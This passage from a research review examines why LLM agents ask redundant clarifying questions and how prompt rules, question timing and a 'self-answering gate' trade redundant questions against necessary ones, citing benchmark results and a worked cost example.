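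Although scores fell, a model that failed to combine the facts in one conversation often succeeded in another with the same facts, so it hadn't lost the ability to combine them. A model's 90th-percentile score across attempts at the same instruction fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also reject a lack of capability as the root cause, and blame a mismatch between what the user intends and how the model interprets it.

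*Found in Conversation* (2026) supports the view that models already have the ability to use information given earlier in a conversation. It describes training models to handle instructions given in pieces, where the only examples of finished answers were the models' own answers to the full instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Since the finished answers came from the model itself, the training probably taught it to apply an existing skill in a new setting. But training changes a model, so the result doesn't prove that the untrained model had retrieved the facts and merely failed to act on them.

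These experiments matter for ordinary use because people spread their requests over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined 8,133 real multi-turn conversations and found that in nearly half, at least one explicit part of the request appeared only in earlier turns. An agent that relied on the latest message alone would have to guess that part or ask for it again.

Newer models do somewhat better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 39% for older models. On Python tasks, some models' accuracy fell by only 10% to 20%. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well agents keep using evidence from earlier in a conversation as the conversation changes. GPT-5's retention was 94.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 73.9%. Both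 models sometimes used tools to fetch the earlier evidence, so a failure could also come from not fetching it.

Laban and colleagues did not set out to study redundant questions. They sort replies into seven kinds, but their clarification category includes questions about information the user has already given as well as information the user has not yet given. Their results show that models can fail to use stated facts, but they don't show how often that failure leads to a question.

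### Failures that don't lead to questions

Another test suggests that models seldom use context successfully, even when it contains everything they need. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts, including the laws of invented countries and manuals for unfamiliar products, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. With the context removed, a model solved less than 1%, so the models could hardly have relied on their training. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later traced 95.5% of the requirements in these tasks to the task or context and found only 0.4% that could not be derived from the context. The rest were too short to judge.

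The models missed less than the low scores suggest. A task has 16.6 grading criteria on average, and a model has to meet all of them to solve it. If each criterion were an independent test, a model that met 92% of them would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Many tasks also require the model to learn a new system of rules, which is much harder than finding Grant's address.

Dou and colleagues labelled the errors in the failed answers. GPT-5.1 had ignored part of the context in 55.3% of them and misused it in 61.5%, and many answers had both errors. Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore less, but every model misused the context in at least 60% of its failures. These labels describe the answers, so they don't prove that a model failed to retrieve a fact it left out. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery using a manual. It left out the required request for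 airspace, although its own explanation mentioned a related error code. It also left out the drone's number and the destination, both of which the user had stated, and didn't ask for either.

The closest thing to a redundant question in *CL-bench* is a refusal, in which a model typically claimed to have too little information although the context contained everything it needed. Refusals made up between 0.3% and 3.3% of each model's errors, so models that failed to use their context nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of saying that information was missing. An agent that never asks a redundant question may therefore still be using its context badly.

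All the models also solved fewer tasks when the input was longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, more than 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. This is consistent with failed retrieval, but the longer inputs came with different tasks, which may have been harder for other reasons. A proper test would keep the task fixed and vary only the amount of text around the fact.

### History that a model reads but does not apply

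*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) comes closer to distinguishing a model's failure to retrieve information from its failure to apply what it has retrieved. The study tested how models choose what to ask about in an interview, without having them write the questions. At each step, a model scored seven opinions that the interviewee might hold, such as the view that school uniforms deny children their individuality. The program selected the highest-scoring opinion, and a simulated interviewee confirmed it half the time, at random. The opinion then went into the history for its topic, marked "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

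The score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a candidate provided valuable information about the interviewee's views. The main prompt also said, "Repeated information makes it less valuable." De Lima and Yang scored the same candidates with and without the history, then repeated the test without that sentence. The table shows the average scores for candidates that closely resembled an opinion the interviewee had already confirmed. A model that discounts repetition should give these candidates lower scores with the history than without it.

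| Model | Repetition mentioned, no history | Repetition mentioned, with history | Not mentioned, no history | Not mentioned, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.823 | 0.257 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.631 | 0.736 | 0.940 | 0.947 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.865 | 0.634 | 0.877 | 0.915 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.931 | 0.708 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

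The history lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.566 when the prompt included the sentence about repetition, but by only 0.012 when it didn't. The history was in the prompt both times. The model could also read it in some detail, because it scored candidates resembling confirmed opinions much lower than those resembling unconfirmed ones (0.257 against 0.649). The added sentence made the history's relevance to the score explicit, without adding any facts about the interviewee. Ministral-3-14B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B showed the same pattern, with smaller drops.

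The two smaller models did not mark down repeats under either prompt. Qwen2.5-7B may have failed to compare the candidates with the history or ignored the instruction, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Ministral-3-8B's score rose when the history was present, so the history probably affected it, but in the wrong direction.

These scores also affected which candidate the program selected. When repetition was mentioned, Qwen2.5-14B's scores led to a candidate resembling a confirmed opinion 21.1% of the time without the history and 4.2% with it. Adding the history also lowered the rate for Llama-3.3-70B, from 21.6% to 3.3%, but raised it for Phi-4-mini, from 34.4% to 46.7%, so giving a model more history can make repetition more likely.

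The high scores without the added sentence may not be a failure, because that prompt asks whether an opinion is valuable information about the person, not whether it is new. A statement that resembles something the person has already confirmed still reveals their views, and an interviewer may want to explore it further, so "yes" could be a sensible answer. The result is better evidence that these models don't treat novelty as relevant by default than that they make mistakes when comparing a candidate with the history.

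An agent completing a task has less reason to seek repeated information, because once it has Grant's address, a second statement of the address is useless to it. If agents choose questions the way these models scored opinions, they could ask for an address they can already find in their context. But De Lima and Yang tested modest-sized open models on near-repeats of opinions, so this remains an inference about how agents behave.

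### Which explanation fits which models

The evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-14B, Ministral-3-14B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B fail to apply the history rather than being unable to retrieve it. In the worked experiment, they would probably behave like the agent in the 16 runs where it found the address only when told to look. The scores don't show whether, without the added sentence, these models failed to detect the repetition or detected it but gave it no weight. Distinguishing between these would require a test like the user's refusal, in which the model has to act on the fact.

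CLARITI's questions became less redundant early in training. This is weaker evidence for the same explanation, because the order of its rewards could also have caused the improvement.

For Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and HY4, no study distinguishes between the three explanations. These agents seldom asked redundant questions when their instructions were complete, so an occasional failed retrieval would be enough to explain the ones they did ask. That holds even if leading models seldom miss a plain sentence about an address, as GPT-5's performance in *MIRAGE* might suggest.

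## Changes at run time and the necessary questions they may suppress

Developers can also change how often an agent asks questions without retraining it, by rewriting its prompt or the software around it. Such a change may remove redundant questions, but it may also stop the agent from asking necessary ones. Task success doesn't reliably show either effect, because agents can succeed after a redundant question or by guessing a missing fact, as some did in *EA-Bench*.

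### Rules in the prompt

The easiest change is to write a rule into the prompt. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add a second model, the clarifier, to an agent that handles customer service for a shop and an airline. After a tool call, the clarifier reads the history and writes at most one question for the user. Its prompt includes the rules "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools" and "Do not repeat previous questions."

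The first rule would cover Grant's address, which was in a file. Neither rule clearly covers a detail that the user volunteered and that no tool can look up. The second rule would also stop the agent from repeating a question that the user overlooked.

These rules did not make an untrained clarifier useful. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent solved 14.9% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without a clarifier. After training with a reward for information gain, the same model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent solved 17.8%. Deng and colleagues did not test the prompt without the two rules, so the rules may still have prevented some questions. They also did not count how many questions were redundant.

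They also varied the maximum number of questions. With a limit of two, runs became shorter (22.1 steps instead of 24.2), but the agent solved no more tasks than it did without asking. Success peaked at over 21% with an intermediate limit. A limit applies to all questions, so a tight one can remove necessary questions as well as redundant ones.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by CLARITI's lead author, measured both unneeded questions and missed ones. Coding agents received either a complete fault report or a vague summary of it, and the study recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. The neutral prompt told agents to ask if something was unclear and otherwise to go ahead "without asking unnecessary questions". Two other prompts encouraged questions more strongly. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of complete reports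 on which the agent asked a question, and the second is the share of vague reports on which it asked nothing.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
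| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing about complete reports, but it also asked nothing about 81% of the vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when strongly encouraged to ask, so reducing one kind doesn't always increase the other. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the model that will use it, with both complete and incomplete tasks.

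These figures are still not redundancy rates, not least because a redundant question about a vague report counts as a correct decision to ask.

### Exploring files before asking

In another experiment, *Ambig-SWE* gave every agent a vague report and made it ask the user for details. The prompt suggested asking before exploring the code, but the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore first and then ask only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions, while Qwen 3 Coder, which asked immediately, averaged 6.0. Both gained about the same amount of information from the answers, measured by how far the answers shifted a numerical representation of what the agent knew.

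This is only weak evidence that exploring first reduces redundant questions. The models differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to give Qwen 3 Coder an extra instruction to ask before starting work. A proper test would have the same model explore first in some runs and ask first in others, then label which of its questions were redundant.

The study does track questions about which files need changing, which agents could often answer from the supplied code. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, asked where a named piece of code was in the project. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations from the user on 9% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 on 12% and DeepSeek-V2 on 31%. Not all of these questions were redundant, because an agent may have to search at length or diagnose the fault to find the right file.

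Getting the locations also seemed to help some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired 59.5% of faults when the user gave it the locations and 37.9% otherwise. Qwen 3 Coder repaired 52.4% with the locations from the user and 55.4% without. The agents chose when to ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that the answers caused the difference. But a developer who forbids such questions should check that the agent can find the files itself.

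Exploration can also reveal necessary questions. An agent discovers the gaps in *HIL-BENCH* only as it works through the materials, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them.

### A separate agent to detect missing information

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses separate agents for detecting missing information and for writing and running code. On incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, this system solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. That pattern is encouraging, but neither result measures how many questions were redundant.

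A later comparison suggests that a separate detector may uncover more gaps without making questions more precise. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its own version of the method on 419 incomplete programming requirements and 80 complete ones, with a list of expected questions for each gap. Averaged over four models, adding the detector raised the share of gaps found from 19.3% to 23.6% but lowered the share of questions that matched a new gap from 41.6% to 33.0%. The requirements were short and the method was a baseline for a competing one, so these results don't contradict the gain on larger coding tasks.

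### Asking too early or too late

The timing of an agent's question can matter as much as its content. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and prevented the agent from asking questions. Instead, the software supplied the missing information after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it normally took with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent received the information at the start or never.

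The table shows results for two of the three task collections. MCP-Atlas tests software tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. A missing goal leaves the required result unclear, while a missing input leaves the data source unspecified. Each score is the average chance of at least one success in three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
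|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% points. The abstract says that waiting past the middle of a run is worse than never asking, but this does not hold in general. On SWE-Bench Pro, even information supplied at the 90% point was followed by higher scores than no information. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

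Gulati and colleagues explain the loss with a simple model. Let V(t) be the value of learning the missing fact after t actions, and C(t) the share of those actions that depended on it. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

Suppose an agent must prepare a quarterly report and doesn't know whether the user means calendar quarters or the company's fiscal quarters. It uses six actions to read files, then four to build a table for calendar quarters. After the reading, C is 0 and the user's answer could still have its full value. After all ten actions, C is 0.4 and at most 60% of that value remains.

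Reading the files first also helps because one of them may define the quarters. If one does, a question before the first action would have been redundant. A question after the tenth action would have come too late to prevent the wrong table. This example suggests that an agent should ask after it has read the relevant files but before it takes the first action that depends on the answer, rather than at a fixed percentage of the run.

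The experiment measures how much agents lose by asking late, but not the risk of asking too early. The software always supplied information that the experimenters had deleted, and no agent took up a user's time with a question it could have answered by reading the next file. The scores therefore can't show when an agent should ask to keep redundant questions to a minimum without losing necessary ones.

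In a further 300 sessions, agents could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first doing so about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but they used only incomplete tasks and didn't label its questions as redundant or necessary.

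Questions can also come too late when software decides when to check for missing information. In one of Deng and colleagues' airline cases, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade with a $600 limit, without saying whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. Their clarifier ran only after tool calls, so it asked after the agent had made the upgrade. Forcing an earlier question would not be enough, since the compulsory questions in *PersonaCUABench* produced no clear gain in task completion.

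### A gate that tries to answer the question

A *self-answering gate* checks each question before the user sees it. The software prompts a model to answer the question from the context and the supplied files. The model must either quote a passage that settles the question or reply that it found none. If the model quotes a passage, the software returns it to the agent and drops the question. Otherwise, the question goes to the user. In the Grant case, the gate would return the sentence naming G ADDR2.

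Such a gate could deal with all three causes of redundant questions, though it helps with unopened files only if it can search them. It must still let through confirmations the user wanted and requests to repeat garbled speech.

The gate can make two kinds of error. If it misses the sentence about Grant, the redundant question reaches the user. If it accepts an address from an old order, it suppresses a necessary question and gives the agent a wrong answer supported by a quotation. A stricter gate drops questions on weaker evidence, so it makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

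Suppose an agent writes 100 questions, 40 redundant and 60 necessary. Each question that reaches the user takes two minutes of their time, including the time to return to other work. When the gate drops a necessary question, the agent guesses and is wrong half the time. When it drops a redundant one, the agent uses the quoted passage correctly. The last four columns give the total minutes lost, each assuming a different number of minutes lost per wrong guess. All the numbers are invented.

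| Gate | Redundant questions asked | Necessary questions asked | Wrong guesses | 5 min each | 10 min each | 30 min each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** |
| Lenient | 16 | 58 | 1 | 153 | 158 | **178** | 268 |
| Medium | 6 | 54 | 3 | 135 | **150** | 210 | 480 |
| Strict | 2 | 44 | 8 | **132** | 172 | 332 | 1,052 |

Which gate wastes the least time overall depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. The strict gate is best when a wrong guess wastes less than 5.6 minutes, the medium gate from 5.6 to 14 minutes, and the lenient gate from 14 to 52. Above 52 minutes, it is best to have no gate and let the agent ask every question. These thresholds assume that an interruption takes two minutes, and they would double if it took four. A developer who looked only at question precision would always choose the strict gate, because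 precision rises from 60% without a gate to 96% with the strict one.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Let p be the probability that the passage settles it, e the chance of a wrong guess if it doesn't, g the cost of a wrong guess and a the cost of an interruption. The gate should drop the question when

(1 − p) × e × g < a.

If e is 0.5 and a is two minutes, skipping the question saves time on average only when p exceeds about 87% for a wrong guess that wastes 30 minutes, or about 97% for one that wastes two hours. A developer could therefore suppress questions about the colour of a spreadsheet heading more readily than questions about a payment. But the rule works only if the model's estimates of p are reliable.

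The best setting also depends on how often the agent asks redundant questions. The medium gate drops 85% of them and 10% of the necessary ones. In the example, it is better than no gate as long as a wrong guess wastes less than about 27 minutes. If only five of the 100 questions were redundant, that limit would fall to about six minutes, because most of the questions the gate dropped would be necessary.

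### A test on short requirements

Fang and colleagues have tested a self-answering gate, though not on an agent with a long record of files and turns. *CONTRA* first generates many possible questions about a programming requirement, each with two plausible answers. One check removes questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. The gate, called Resolution, then drops a question only if it can cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

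For each remaining question, *CONTRA* writes three programs for each of the two answers and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different stable outputs. It then asks up to five of the questions it kept, using the user's earlier replies to skip any that no longer need an answer.

The researchers removed one part at a time with GPT-5-mini as the model. The last column follows from the two shares they report.

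| Version | Questions matching a new gap | Gaps found | Questions asked per 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 36.2% | 34.6% | 95 |
| Without Resolution | 26.5% | 32.4% | 122 |
| Without the program comparison | 28.0% | 38.9% | 139 |
| Without selection from earlier replies | 21.0% | 36.7% | 175 |

Without the gate, the method asked more questions and found slightly fewer gaps. Each task allowed at most five questions, so questions about details already stated probably replaced useful ones. The gate therefore did not reduce the total number of necessary questions in this test, although it may have dropped some individual ones.

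The other two filters did involve a trade-off. Removing the program comparison uncovered about four more gaps per 100, but each took roughly ten additional questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed gap is compared with an extra question, as in the worked example. Selection from earlier replies greatly reduced the number of questions but also missed about two more gaps per 100. Besides checking for answers, it chooses the order of questions and when to stop, so its result can't be credited to a context check alone.

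As in *HIL-BENCH*, unmatched questions are not necessarily redundant, so these results don't provide a redundancy rate. The researchers tested only one level of strictness and removed the gate from only one model's system. The method also deliberately generates many candidate questions, so the gate has more to remove than it would with an agent that seldom asks. A short requirement is easy to search, but in a long context the gate could miss the same sentence the agent missed. No study described here has varied a gate's strictness on long tasks while counting both redundant questions and necessary questions left unasked.

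Better questions also improved the finished programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% passed their tests under *CONTRA*, compared with 62.5% under a plain prompt. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%.

Fang and colleagues also built an add-on for Claude Code that reports unresolved choices after the work is done. On 40 small coding tasks, the share of reported choices that came with an alternative interpretation rose from 7.1% to 47.8%. A gate could use a similar report to list the questions it had dropped and the answers the agent had used, so the user could catch mistakes. That would help with code that the user can still revise, but it would come too late if the agent had already shipped a parcel to the wrong address.
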